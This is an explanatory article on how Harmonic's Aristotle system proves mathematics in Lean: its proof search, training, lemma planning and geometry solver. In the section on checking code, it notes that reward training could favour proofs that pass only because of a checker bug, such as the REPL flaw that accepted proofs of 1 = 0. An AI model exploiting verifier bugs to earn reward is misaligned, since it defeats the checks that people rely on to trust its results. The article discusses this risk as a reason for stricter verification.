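# How Harmonic's Aristotle theorem prover works, according to its 2025 technical report

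## The problem Aristotle is given and what counts as a solution

Aristotle is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded Harmonic, the company that makes it, in 2023. On July 28, 2025, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues' *Aristotle* (2025), a technical report by Harmonic staff released that October, explains how the 2025 version works. Harmonic now sells Aristotle as an agent that takes problems in English or edits files in a customer's Lean project, according to its *The AI agent that proves software correct* (2026).

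The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship in mathematics for high-school students. Contestants face six problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculator. They must give a complete proof for each problem, which markers score out of seven points. Gold in 2025 required 35 of the 42 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5, as did three members of the UK team, who scored exactly 35 with full marks on those problems and zero on Problem 6.

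### What a Lean proof looks like

Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, in prose and symbols, and skip the steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof must include every step, because a program checks it. Several languages exist for writing formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean users almost always build on a shared library called Mathlib rather than starting from bare logic. Mathlib holds about 220,000 theorems and 107,000 definitions, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*.

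A small example shows most of the parts involved. It is adapted from Harmonic's September 2025 engineering post, *Running Lean at Scale*, with new names and added comments. The claim is that if x = 2 or x = −2, then x·x = 4.

```lean
theorem square_is_four (x : ℤ) (hx : x = 2 ∨ x = -2) : x * x = 4 := by
  rcases hx with hpos | hneg      -- split into two cases
  · rw [hpos]                     -- the goal becomes 2 * 2 = 4
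    rfl                           -- both sides compute to 4
  · have key : (-2 : ℤ) * -2 = 4 := by
      sorry                       -- the missing step
    rw [hneg]
    exact key
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces an integer x and a hypothesis `hx` (x is 2 or −2), followed by a colon and the claim to prove. Everything after `by` is a series of tactics, commands that each perform one proof step. The proof state between any two tactics consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. At the start, the facts are x and `hx`, and the only goal is x·x = 4.

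The tactic `rcases` splits the "or" into two cases, each with its own goal. In the first case, `rw` replaces x with 2, and `rfl` closes the goal because both sides evaluate to the same number, so no goals remain in that case. The second case uses a lemma, a smaller statement that helps prove the main one. The lemma here is −2·−2 = 4, and it has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where its proof should be. The last two lines use the lemma as if it had been proved. Lean compiles the file but prints a warning. Aristotle's job is to replace a `sorry` like this one with tactics that leave no goals.

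Tactics can be complex programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. Tactics build a proof term, an explicit record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a small core program called the kernel checks that term. According to the *Tactic Proofs* chapter of The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, a faulty tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message at worst.

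The kernel accepts `sorry` because Lean implements it with an axiom, sorryAx. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and this one supplies a proof of any statement, true or false. Lean tracks every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and prints the list on request, as Lean's *Axioms* explains. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, such as the one that makes two statements equal when each implies the other. If sorryAx is in the list, the proof of the theorem, or of another theorem it relies on, is incomplete.

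### Why Aristotle uses both kinds of proof

Harmonic trains Aristotle by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Lean automatically checks which attempts succeed, across many areas of mathematics, and Achim and colleagues call this a "reliable and fast reward signal". A person or another model would have to judge prose proofs, but people are slow and models can be wrong. Achim and colleagues point out that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one, even for people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also reached gold level on the 2025 problems, produced prose solutions that human judges had to grade.

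Mathematicians can't personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation describes this as a trust bottleneck, and formal proofs ease it because they make a stranger's theorem as safe to use as a colleague's. Because formal proofs can be checked automatically, people can also break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together without worrying that one piece is wrong, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes. Aristotle works on hard problems in much the same way, with a model in place of the collaborators.

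Aristotle uses prose as well as Lean for two reasons. First, Mathlib is big for a formal library, but far more mathematics exists in natural language, and a model that learned only from Lean code would miss nearly all of it. Second, prose makes planning easier, because one can write "first show the sequence is bounded, then look at its largest prime factor" before working out whether either step holds, while Lean requires exact types and hypotheses from the first line. Prose plans do contain mistakes, often subtle ones, but Aristotle can tolerate them because no prose counts toward a solution until a formal version passes the checker.

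### A problem's route through the system

Aristotle has three components. The Lean proof search takes code with gaps marked `sorry` and tries to fill each gap tactic by tactic, using a large language model to propose the steps. The lemma-based informal reasoning system writes prose proofs, splits them into lemmas and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The geometry solver works on plane geometry problems outside Lean.

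A person at Harmonic translates an Olympiad problem's statement from prose into Lean by hand. If the problem asks for an unknown, such as the constant c = 4 in Problem 3, a language model with some programming tools first proposes candidate answers. The geometry solver handles plane geometry. For all other problems, the informal reasoning system drafts a proof in prose, reorganizes it as a chain of short lemmas, writes their statements in Lean and corrects any errors Lean reports. Next, the proof search tries to prove the lemmas and then the main theorem, and can use any lemmas already proved. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas were proved, revises the list and repeats the process. In its largest runs, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds on the model's own attempts at the problem. Once the search has closed every goal, the proof goes through a final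 check.

### The rule for a solved problem

Achim and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the system produces a complete proof in Lean 4 and Mathlib, without unsound axioms like sorryAx. Aristotle may reason in prose or run code to find an answer, but neither counts as a solution by itself. Unlike the Olympiad, where an incomplete argument can receive some points, this standard gives no partial credit. For geometry, they require a machine-verified solution but not necessarily a Lean proof, so the guarantee of correctness depends on different software.

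The rule is also limited because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction. If the translator leaves out a condition, or writes "less than" where the problem has "at most", the kernel will still accept a correct proof of the mistranslated statement.

This makes the translation of the problem by hand especially important. It was the only human formalization in Harmonic's evaluation, while the many lemma statements were autoformalized, meaning that a model translated them into Lean. Errors in the lemmas are less serious. A badly translated lemma may be false, in which case the search will fail to prove it, or true but useless, in which case the search has wasted some effort. Neither can make the proof of the main theorem wrong, because the kernel still requires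 a valid argument for the theorem as stated. But the kernel can't detect a bad translation of the problem itself, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Harmonic's July announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, presents the proofs as needing no human checking. This is fair for the Lean proofs themselves, but someone still has to compare the formal statements with the original problems, which is a much smaller job than refereeing the arguments.

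### Running and checking the code

A program that Harmonic calls the REPL, short for read-eval-print loop, connects the language model to Lean. Lean's usual interface suits a person typing in an editor, whereas proof search involves trying a tactic, checking the result, and backing up to try another. The REPL has four basic operations. It can run a whole Lean file and return a proof state for each `sorry`. It can apply a single tactic to a state and return the resulting states, or none if the tactic finished the goal. It can also export a state as data and import a state that another process exported, so the search can spread its branches over many machines.

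Language models run on GPUs, but Lean runs on CPUs, and the search needs far more CPUs than Harmonic's GPU machines have. Harmonic therefore runs the REPL as a separate service that can grow to hundreds of thousands of CPUs. To save money, it rents machines that the cloud provider may take back at any moment. An early design tied each connection to one machine, which held that connection's proof states, and it handled broken connections badly. Harmonic's engineers then found that the states compress to about 8% of their original size, small enough to send with every request. Each request now contains everything needed to rebuild its state, so the machines are stateless and any of them can apply any tactic to any state. A central router sends each request to an idle CPU and, if a machine disappears mid-job, sends the job to another.

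Applying tactics one at a time can let false proofs through, which is why a final check is necessary. Harmonic built its REPL on the Lean community's public one, whose step-by-step mode Lean's documentation labels experimental. In April 2025, Matěj Kripner pointed out that the public version accepted proofs of 1 = 0 that were one to three lines long, including one that cited the theorem itself. Morrison (2025) explained in *request for help on the REPL* that proofs built in step-by-step mode never reached the kernel. The kernel rejects unfinished proof terms, and the REPL never sent it the finished ones. When a user submitted the same code as a whole declaration, Lean reported the error. Contributors patched the public REPL within days.

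Harmonic deals with this in two places. During the search, its REPL can apply stricter checks to the terms that tactics produce, which catches many errors before the search builds on them. Once the search finds a proof, the system writes it out as a self-contained Lean file and runs the file from the top. This run checks for kernel errors, lists the axioms the proof uses and identifies which of the file's lemmas the proof needed.

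The axiom list matters more for Aristotle than for a short handwritten proof because Aristotle's proofs can depend on a great many lemmas. Lean's editor marks a theorem as approved even when a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`, but the axiom list shows the gap however deep it is. The list also shows less serious dependencies, such as the extra axiom that appears when a proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code.

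The Lean Language Reference now recommends a stricter check for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it groups with possibly malicious ones. The check uses a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, and can run several independently written kernels in addition to Lean's own. Achim and colleagues describe a final check closer to the manual's second level, which requires kernel acceptance and a clean list of axioms. That protects well against honest mistakes, but it is less clear that it is enough for a system trained on reward, since such training rewards any proof that passes, including one that passes because of a bug like the 1 = 0 bug. Harmonic has at least published its Olympiad proofs on GitHub, where anyone with Lean can run them again.

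## Searching for a proof step by step, and training the model that guides the search

Aristotle's language model proposes proof steps and Lean runs them, and the search must then choose which of the resulting positions to work on next. The search design derives from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero explores a tree of possible moves, guided by a neural network that acts as both a policy, which suggests moves, and a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

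*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta, 2022) adapted this method to mathematics, with proof states as the positions and tactics as the moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad, uses a similar method. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives AlphaProof's formulas. Achim and colleagues describe Aristotle's search only in words, but most of their rules closely resemble published ones.

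### States and actions

The search starts from the state that Lean returns for each `sorry`. The policy then proposes an action, a piece of text that Lean runs as code. It may contain one or more tactics, along with comments. Like a single tactic, an action can lead to several new states or none. It can also state an intermediate claim and leave a new `sorry` in place of the proof, which makes the claim a separate state.

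Aristotle normally gives each goal a separate state, so the search can work on each one independently. This fails when goals share an unknown. Suppose the task is to show that some even number is greater than 3, and a tactic leaves the choice of number for later. The remaining goals are to show that the number is even and that it is greater than 3. Choosing 5 settles the second goal but makes the first impossible. Such an unknown is called a metavariable in Lean, and Aristotle keeps the goals together in one state if any of them contains a metavariable. Goals that come from an explicit `sorry` always get their own states, so Aristotle doesn't allow metavariables in them.

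### Proposing actions

A chess player has a limited number of legal moves, but there is no limit to the tactics one could try on a goal, because a tactic can contain any expression. The policy can therefore only take samples. Aristotle takes a few at first and more as the search returns to the same state, a technique called progressive widening. In AlphaProof's version, the policy samples another batch of tactics at a state when

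n ≤ C·N^α

where n is the number of times it has already sampled there, N is the number of visits to the state, and C and α are constants. With the invented values C = 1 and α = 1/2, a state with three batches gets a fourth at nine visits, while a state with nine batches has to wait for its 81st visit to get a tenth. The search wastes little on states it rarely visits, but it can keep looking for a missing idea in a promising one. Lample and colleagues' system was less forgiving. If the proof checker rejected every tactic in the sample for a goal, the system marked the goal as invalid and stopped considering it.

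The prompt for each sample contains the current state and the actions that led to it, plus a prose proof if one is available. Achim and colleagues found that including the past actions reduced circular attempts, such as expanding an expression and then factoring it again, even though in theory the state already contains everything needed to finish the proof. The history also helps the model continue the strategy it has started. Without it, the model would have to branch at every state to cover all the possible strategies.

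### Merging equivalent states

Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state. For instance, two rewrites may give the same result in either order, and a plain tree would store and search that result twice. Aristotle avoids this by merging two states if they have the same goals, available facts and variable names. It also merges actions with equivalent effects, so two ways of writing the same step count as one action.

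Merging turns the tree into a graph, in which several paths can meet at one state. The method is therefore called Monte Carlo Graph Search. Czech, Korus and Kersting had already proposed it for AlphaZero in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). In the worst case, each step of the search is slower than on a tree, because the system may have to update every state in the graph rather than only those along one path. Achim and colleagues saw no such bottleneck in practice. Merging can also cause problems because a few tactics, including the general-purpose `aesop`, use information from outside the state, so they can behave differently in two states that look identical. The team reports working around this but gives no details. It also doesn't explain which history goes into the prompt when a state has more than one.

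Graphs can also contain loops, but a proof must not depend on itself. A proof in Aristotle is therefore a loop-free part of the graph, with exactly one successful action for each state and all the states that action leads to. Lample and colleagues' system deletes any tactic that closes a loop, which they acknowledge may remove some valid proofs. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, open-source prover that merges less. It combines duplicates only among the direct results of a single state, and discards any step that returns to a state already on the current path.

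### Choosing where to search next

A state is provable if at least one action from it leads only to provable states. Lample and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player picks a tactic and the opponent replies with the hardest goal that tactic leaves, so a proof is a strategy for the first player that beats every reply.

To pick an action, AlphaZero gives each one a score and takes the highest:

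score = Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's estimated value, based on the search so far. P is the prior, which measures how strongly the policy favors the action before any search. N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried this action, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy favors but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

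Achim and colleagues don't write out the variant of this rule that Aristotle uses, but they do explain its prior, which is the share of samples that propose the action. If five out of eight samples amount to the same action, its prior is 5/8, even if the model wrote them differently. Using the probability that the model assigns to the exact text would penalize actions that can be written in many ways, because each version gets only part of the probability.

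Here is an invented example of the standard rule, with c = 1 and N = 16:

| Action | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The policy prefers X, but ten visits to it have given disappointing results, so the search chooses Y. If Q is an average over visits and this visit to Y returns a value of 0, Y's average falls to 0.33 and its score to 0.51. X's score is then 0.52, so the search goes back to X.

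Suppose instead that Y looks good and leaves two states to prove. Aristotle works first on the state with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is the state's estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty. If the bounds are 0.8 and 0.3, it starts with the second state. Y is useless unless both states can be proved, so it makes sense to find out early if the harder one can't be proved.

AlphaProof reaches nearly the same rule by replacing Q with 1 − Q in its formula when it chooses between goals. Maximizing 1 − Q plus a bonus is the same as minimizing Q minus the bonus, a lower confidence bound. A state can therefore get priority either because it looks hard or because the search has hardly visited it.

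Lample and colleagues argue against exploring one goal at a time, because a goal that looks easy may be impossible, and a search that concentrates on the harder-looking goals could take a long time to detect this. Their search follows all of an action's goals on every pass and multiplies their values. Two goals with values of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.24, whereas AlphaProof would take the minimum, 0.3. A weakness of multiplying is that it treats goals as independent, so ten easy goals with values of 0.9 each give only 0.35. Aristotle's allowance for uncertainty should make it somewhat less likely to neglect a goal, but Achim and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

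### Searching for a disproof

Some states are hard to prove because they are false. Aristotle therefore also lets the search try to prove the goal's logical negation in every state with a single goal. The search can devote part of its effort to this option, as it would to any other action.

The negation has to include the hypotheses. Suppose the goal is x < 5 and the only known fact is x > 0. Negating the goal alone would mean proving x ≥ 5 from x > 0, which is also impossible. The useful negation is that some x satisfies both x > 0 and x ≥ 5, and x = 7 proves it. AlphaProof moves all the hypotheses into the statement before negating it.

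A successful disproof lets the search abandon the state, along with every action that depends on it. The original theorem may still be true, because a tactic can discard a fact that the proof needed. Only a disproof of the starting statement shows that the theorem itself is false. Such disproofs helped AlphaProof with the 2024 Olympiad problems that asked for an unknown answer. A language model gave it hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

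Aristotle's best-documented disproofs come from the Lean companion to *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. Given a few chapters, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written. One of them, on Newton's approximation, characterizes the derivative. It states that a function f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0, all points x of the domain close enough to x₀ satisfy

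|f(x) − f(x₀) − L·(x − x₀)| < ε·|x − x₀|

The idea is that a straight line approximates f very well near x₀. But the points near x₀ include x₀ itself, where both sides of the inequality are zero, so the condition requires 0 < 0. Aristotle's counterexample was the constant function 0, which has derivative 0 at the point 0. Replacing "less than" with "at most" fixes the problem, and the current version of the exercise in *Analysis.Section_10_1*, the companion's page on derivatives, no longer has the strict inequality.

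The three other false exercises also failed on details:

- One gave a formula for the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) at every real number, including x = 1, where the function blows up.
- One claimed that 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of 3 and the interval from 1 to 2, although nothing else in the set is within a distance of 1/2 from it.
- One made a claim about the least upper bound of any bounded set, but forgot to exclude the empty set.

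Aristotle proved all the other exercises it received, two of them without using one of the stated assumptions. One says that a union of n closed sets is closed, which is true even without the assumption n ≥ 1. The other says that a point can't be both a limit point and an isolated point of a set. Its proof didn't need the assumption that the point is adherent to the set, meaning that the set has points arbitrarily close to it. The companion's maintainers corrected the four errors and removed both assumptions.

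These cases show that Aristotle can find counterexamples in material written for people. They are weaker evidence for the search's negation step, because Achim and colleagues don't say whether the disproofs came from that step or from a separate request to disprove each exercise.

### Reasoning in prose during the search

Before it writes an action, the model reasons in prose, at a length that varies from step to step. Later steps can't see this hidden reasoning, but the model can leave notes for them as comments in the Lean code, which stay in the action history. In one published proof, about maps between algebraic structures, the model comments that the first task is to show that a certain map is injective, and it explains most of the following steps in further comments.

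Harmonic forced the model to write comments early in training. Later the model wrote them almost everywhere without being forced, and Achim and colleagues take this as confirmation that the comments help the search. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the model learns from its own successful proofs. If those already contain comments, it will learn to write them whether or not they helped. A comparison with a model trained without comments would be more convincing, but the team doesn't report one.

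Harmonic also uses the variable length of the hidden reasoning in training. The length indicates which goals needed the extra thought, and Harmonic uses this to train the model only on reasoning that was useful.

### Training the model

Harmonic starts with a pretrained language model and improves it by expert iteration. The search finds proofs that the model would be unlikely to write in one go, the model trains on those proofs, and the improved model then guides a better search. A single model acts as both policy and value function, and the prompts for the two tasks differ only in a marker. Harmonic's model for the Olympiad problems had more than 200 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion for AlphaProof's network.

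This kind of training needs many statements to prove. Harmonic draws on public collections and its own data, which are too large to translate into Lean by hand. A model writes a first translation, the system evaluates it using signals from Lean, and a correction step follows. Achim and colleagues give neither the number of statements nor the error rate, but figures for AlphaProof suggest how difficult the translation is. Hubert and colleagues turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, their translator got 60% right on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

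As Hubert and colleagues point out, a mistranslated statement is still a valid Lean problem, and the system can learn from proving or disproving it. Harmonic is more selective. It trains the policy on proofs that the search has found, after filtering out trivial ones. If the data include a prose proof, a judge also predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and Harmonic drops those judged unfaithful. This should help when, for example, a translation accidentally includes contradictory hypotheses, because the resulting statement has a valid proof that is unrelated to the original mathematics.

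The value function needs examples of failure as well as success. Harmonic trains it on proved states from successful proofs, and on nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. The effort matters because a state may be unproved only because the search hasn't spent much time on it. Lample and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring this difference. On a set of 160 mathematical identities, their system proved 78.1% when the training targets for unproved states were graded estimates from the search, 63.1% when every unproved state counted as a failure, and 65.6% with no value function. The effect was much smaller on a second collection of theorems, where treating unproved states as failures still beat having no value function. Disproved states avoid this problem because they are certain failures, so Aristotle's negation search also produces good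 training data.

Harmonic gets additional training examples by presenting subgoals as main theorems. In the earlier example, proving that −2·−2 = 4 could become a small training problem. A search that fails to prove its main theorem may still have proved many smaller statements, which can then be used for training.

After a search, Aristotle also looks for shorter proofs by skipping unnecessary actions and applying suggestions from Lean's style checker. Achim and colleagues don't measure how this affects training, but Lample and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could be large. Their system proved 78.1% of the identities when its policy learned from only the shortest proof of each solved goal, compared with 40.6% when it learned from every proof the search had found.

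Training can reduce the amount of search a problem needs. AlphaProof's final version solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 passes of its search. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more passes. Fewer passes don't necessarily mean less computation, though. Wang and colleagues found that their model took fewer steps as training went on, but each step contained more tactics and took more computation. The trained model also stated more intermediate claims and organized its proofs around them, instead of making one small adjustment after another.

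## Breaking a problem into lemmas, and solving geometry separately

Aristotle's search can solve many university-level and Olympiad-level problems without help, but a long proof also needs a plan. The informal reasoning system supplies this plan as a list of lemmas. Proved lemmas appear above the theorem in the Lean file, so the policy can use them like results from Mathlib.

### From a prose proof to a list of lemmas

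Achim and colleagues describe four steps, each of which is a request to a language model:

1. Write an informal proof of the theorem.
2. Restructure the proof as a sequence of lemmas that build on one another, each with a very short proof.
3. Translate the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Correct the translations, using any error messages from Lean.

Each step consists of several smaller requests, so the model can review and edit its first answer. The search then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem.

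Lean's error messages reveal some mistakes in the lemmas, such as a misspelled name or an expression of the wrong type, but a false statement can still compile. For example, a model might write that n − 1 < n for every natural number n. This compiles, but it is false at n = 0, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Achim and colleagues call the process noisy and expect both gaps in the prose and errors in the translations to remain. They report that it still produces enough good lemmas to improve clearly on the search alone, but they give no figures.

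Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) measured the performance of an early version of this idea in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, using Isabelle, another language for formal proofs. A person or a language model drafts a proof in prose, a second model turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover tries to fill the gaps. In one example, the claim is that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The outline starts from the fact that (a − 5/28)² is never negative. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and the claim follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The outline states each of these steps and leaves its justification to the prover.

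The prover alone solved 20.9% of a test set of 244 competition problems. It solved 39.3% with outlines based on human proofs and 38.9% with outlines based on a language model's proofs. Drafts by a model often contain errors, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a draft only has to lead to a good outline. When they removed the prose proofs, the success rate was still 34.0%, so most of the improvement came from having a large model write out intermediate steps formally, and a smaller part from the prose. Models have changed a great deal since 2022, and Harmonic hasn't published the same comparison for Aristotle.

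### Revising the list after a failure

After a failed attempt, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model for a revised list that keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. The new lemmas then go through translation, correction and search as before. In Jiang and colleagues' method, by contrast, an attempt fails if the prover leaves even one gap, and the next attempt starts from another outline.

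An attempt can fail because its strategy doesn't work, in which case the model needs a different argument for the missing part. It can also fail because the steps of a sound strategy are too large for the search, in which case the model needs to insert smaller lemmas between them. Harmonic prompts the model to consider both possibilities. The search can also disprove a lemma, which would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the strategy or the translation, but the labels that Achim and colleagues describe record only whether a lemma was proved. For the Olympiad, Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel to sample different prose proofs, and put individual copies through several rounds of revision.

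Problem 4 of the 2025 Olympiad shows how a flawed prose proof can still lead to a correct formal one. The task is to find all possible first terms of an infinite sequence of positive integers in which each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. Every term must have at least three proper divisors, which are divisors other than the number itself. Starting from 72, the next term is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 then repeats forever because 39 + 26 + 13 = 78. Starting from 24, the sequence goes 26, 16, 14, 10, 8, 7 and stops, because 7 has only one proper divisor.

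One of Aristotle's prose proofs makes two mistakes in a case where a term is smaller than the one before it. The first is the claim that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" from there, which needs its own argument because a single decrease doesn't guarantee that all later steps are decreases. The second is the claim that an infinite sequence can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. A strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant, and if it consists of positive integers, it can't be infinite. Only a weakly decreasing sequence, in which neighboring terms may be equal, can settle at a constant value. The surrounding text used "decreasing" for a single decrease, a strictly decreasing sequence, and a weakly decreasing sequence.

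The basic idea is still sound, because a sequence of positive integers can't shrink forever. Odd terms give a simple example of the missing argument. All divisors of an odd number are odd, and the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so every term after an odd term is also odd. The three largest proper divisors of an odd number N are at most N/3, N/5 and N/7, which add up to less than N. Each term after an odd term is therefore smaller than the one before it, so an infinite sequence can't contain an odd term.

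Aristotle kept the main ideas of its prose proof and filled the gaps while formalizing it. Lean can't accept a proof that mixes up the three meanings of "decreasing", since each is a different formal statement. Achim and colleagues say that the comments in the finished Lean code amount to a corrected prose proof, because they follow the structure of the checked code. This is plausible, but Lean ignores comments, so a reader has to compare them with the code before relying on them.

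### Learning from failed attempts

The lemma list passes information from one round to the next without changing the model. In its largest runs, Harmonic also uses test-time training, which updates the model while it is working on a problem. Aristotle first makes several attempts at the main problem and the lemmas from all the parallel runs. If the main problem is still unsolved, Harmonic retrains the model on records of those searches and uses the updated model for the next attempts. AlphaProof also trains on a problem while trying to solve it, but it practices on variants that a language model writes.

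Retraining allows a lemma proved for one proof plan to help with lemmas in another. Suppose one plan for a problem uses divisibility and another uses inequalities. A lemma proved for the first plan may not be useful as a fact in the second, but the tactics that proved it may work there too. After training on the successful search, the model can use those tactics in every plan. Achim and colleagues observed that this sped up the processing of lemmas during the Olympiad run.

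Harmonic also found that training the model on its own successful proofs was useful for unfamiliar definitions. A new definition in Lean often comes with only a few basic facts, so even a simple result about it can take a long chain of small steps. After training on its first successful chains, the model can produce similar ones more easily, almost as if someone had added ready-made theorems to the library.

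Before the Olympiad, test-time training let Aristotle solve hard problems that the original model hadn't solved with the same amount of search. Achim and colleagues don't say how many problems this was or how much computation the retraining used. Retraining such a large model takes a lot of computation, so equal amounts of search don't mean equal total computation.

### How the geometry solver reasons

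Aristotle uses a separate solver for plane geometry, based on Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, uses a specialized language because geometry is hard to translate into general languages such as Lean, so there are very few formal proofs to learn from. This language describes points and a short list of relations between them, such as equal lengths, parallel lines and four points on a circle.

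This makes the language easy to search but limits what it can express. According to Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the original version covered 66% of Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Their extended version covers 88%, but it still can't handle inequalities or problems with an arbitrary number of points. Aristotle used Lean to prove Problem 1 of the 2025 Olympiad, which involves an arbitrary number of lines in the plane. The geometry solver handled Problem 2, which begins with two intersecting circles and asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a third circle (International Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2025 Problems*, 2025).

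The solver's core method is DD/AR (deductive database and algebraic reasoning). The deductive database applies a fixed list of geometric theorems. *Rules*, the documentation for Newclid, an open-source successor to AlphaGeometry, includes the rule that the line through the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. Whenever the known facts match a rule's conditions, the solver adds the rule's conclusion to the known facts.

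Algebraic reasoning handles the many small calculations with angles and lengths. It represents the direction of a line by its angle to a fixed axis, and treats directions that differ by 180° as equal. Suppose AB and EF are both perpendicular to CD. Then

dir(AB) − dir(CD) = 90° and dir(CD) − dir(EF) = 90°.

Adding the equations gives dir(AB) − dir(EF) = 180°, which counts as 0°, so AB and EF have the same direction. The engine also takes logarithms to turn ratios of lengths into linear equations, because log(AB/CD) = log AB − log CD. It can then combine all the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems.

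Each half of DD/AR supplies facts for the other. For example, algebra may show that two pairs of angles are equal. A rule then identifies a pair of similar triangles, which give new ratios for the algebra. The process continues until the engine reaches the goal or can derive no new facts.

### Why it needs extra points

DD/AR reasons only about the points it has, and many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. An example is the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. Here it is in Newclid's input language, adapted from an example in the Newclid documentation:

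```
a b c = triangle a b c;
d = on_tline d c a b, on_tline d b a c
| e = on_line e b d, on_line e a c
? perp b c a d
```

The first two lines define a triangle ABC and the point D where the altitudes from B and C meet. The goal, on the last line, is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC, which means D is also on the altitude from A. The line that starts with a bar adds an auxiliary point, E, where BD meets AC.

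The proof uses two pairs of similar triangles, all of which have E as a vertex, so no rule could match them before E was added. Triangles ABE and DCE both have a right angle at E, and their angles at B and C are equal because BE ⊥ AC and CD ⊥ AB. They are therefore similar, and AE/BE = DE/CE. This makes the right triangles AED and BEC similar as well, so AD makes the same angle with AC as BC makes with BE. Since AC ⊥ BE, AD ⊥ BC.

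One could add any number of points to a diagram, and each allows further constructions, so AlphaGeometry uses a language model to choose which to add. When DD/AR gets stuck, the model proposes a point, the engine runs again on the larger diagram, and the cycle repeats. To make training data, Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used points that weren't needed to state its conclusion, those points became examples of auxiliary constructions. This produced more than 100 million theorems, about 9% of which needed auxiliary points.

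Achim and colleagues describe Aristotle's deduction engine in detail but say little about how it gets its auxiliary points. Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* states that the solver needs an AI model to supply these points when deduction fails, and that Harmonic used synthetic data to train Aristotle for this task. Harmonic also released the algorithm that generates the data.

### What Harmonic changed in the engine

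Harmonic's solver combines two programs. Newclid reads the problem and writes out the proof, while Yuclid, a new engine written in C++, carries out the deductions. Sicca, Xia and colleagues presented the first version of Newclid in a 2024 paper, *Newclid*, and two of them later contributed to Aristotle.

Yuclid gets much of its speed by checking rules against a diagram before it tries to prove anything. A figure with 20 points contains up to 1,140 triangles, and so about 650,000 pairs, and testing every pair for similarity at every stage would be slow. Yuclid has coordinates for all the points, so it can first list the cases where a rule's conditions and conclusion are numerically true. The main loop then considers only those cases. Because a match in the diagram isn't a proof, the engine still has to derive the relevant facts.

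Some conditions come directly from the diagram, such as three points not lying on one line. Newclid's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each finished proof lists these numerical checks and the algebraic steps. Replying to Meiburg (2025) in the online discussion *Harmonic*, Lean expert Joseph Myers regards geometry solutions that depend on such checks as informal.

Yuclid also saves its unfinished algebra. For example, if the target is x = z and Yuclid has established only x = y, it reduces the target to y = z and stores that. If it later establishes y = z, it can finish the proof without starting over. Many rules may use the same statement, so Yuclid stores each statement once and shares the progress among those rules.

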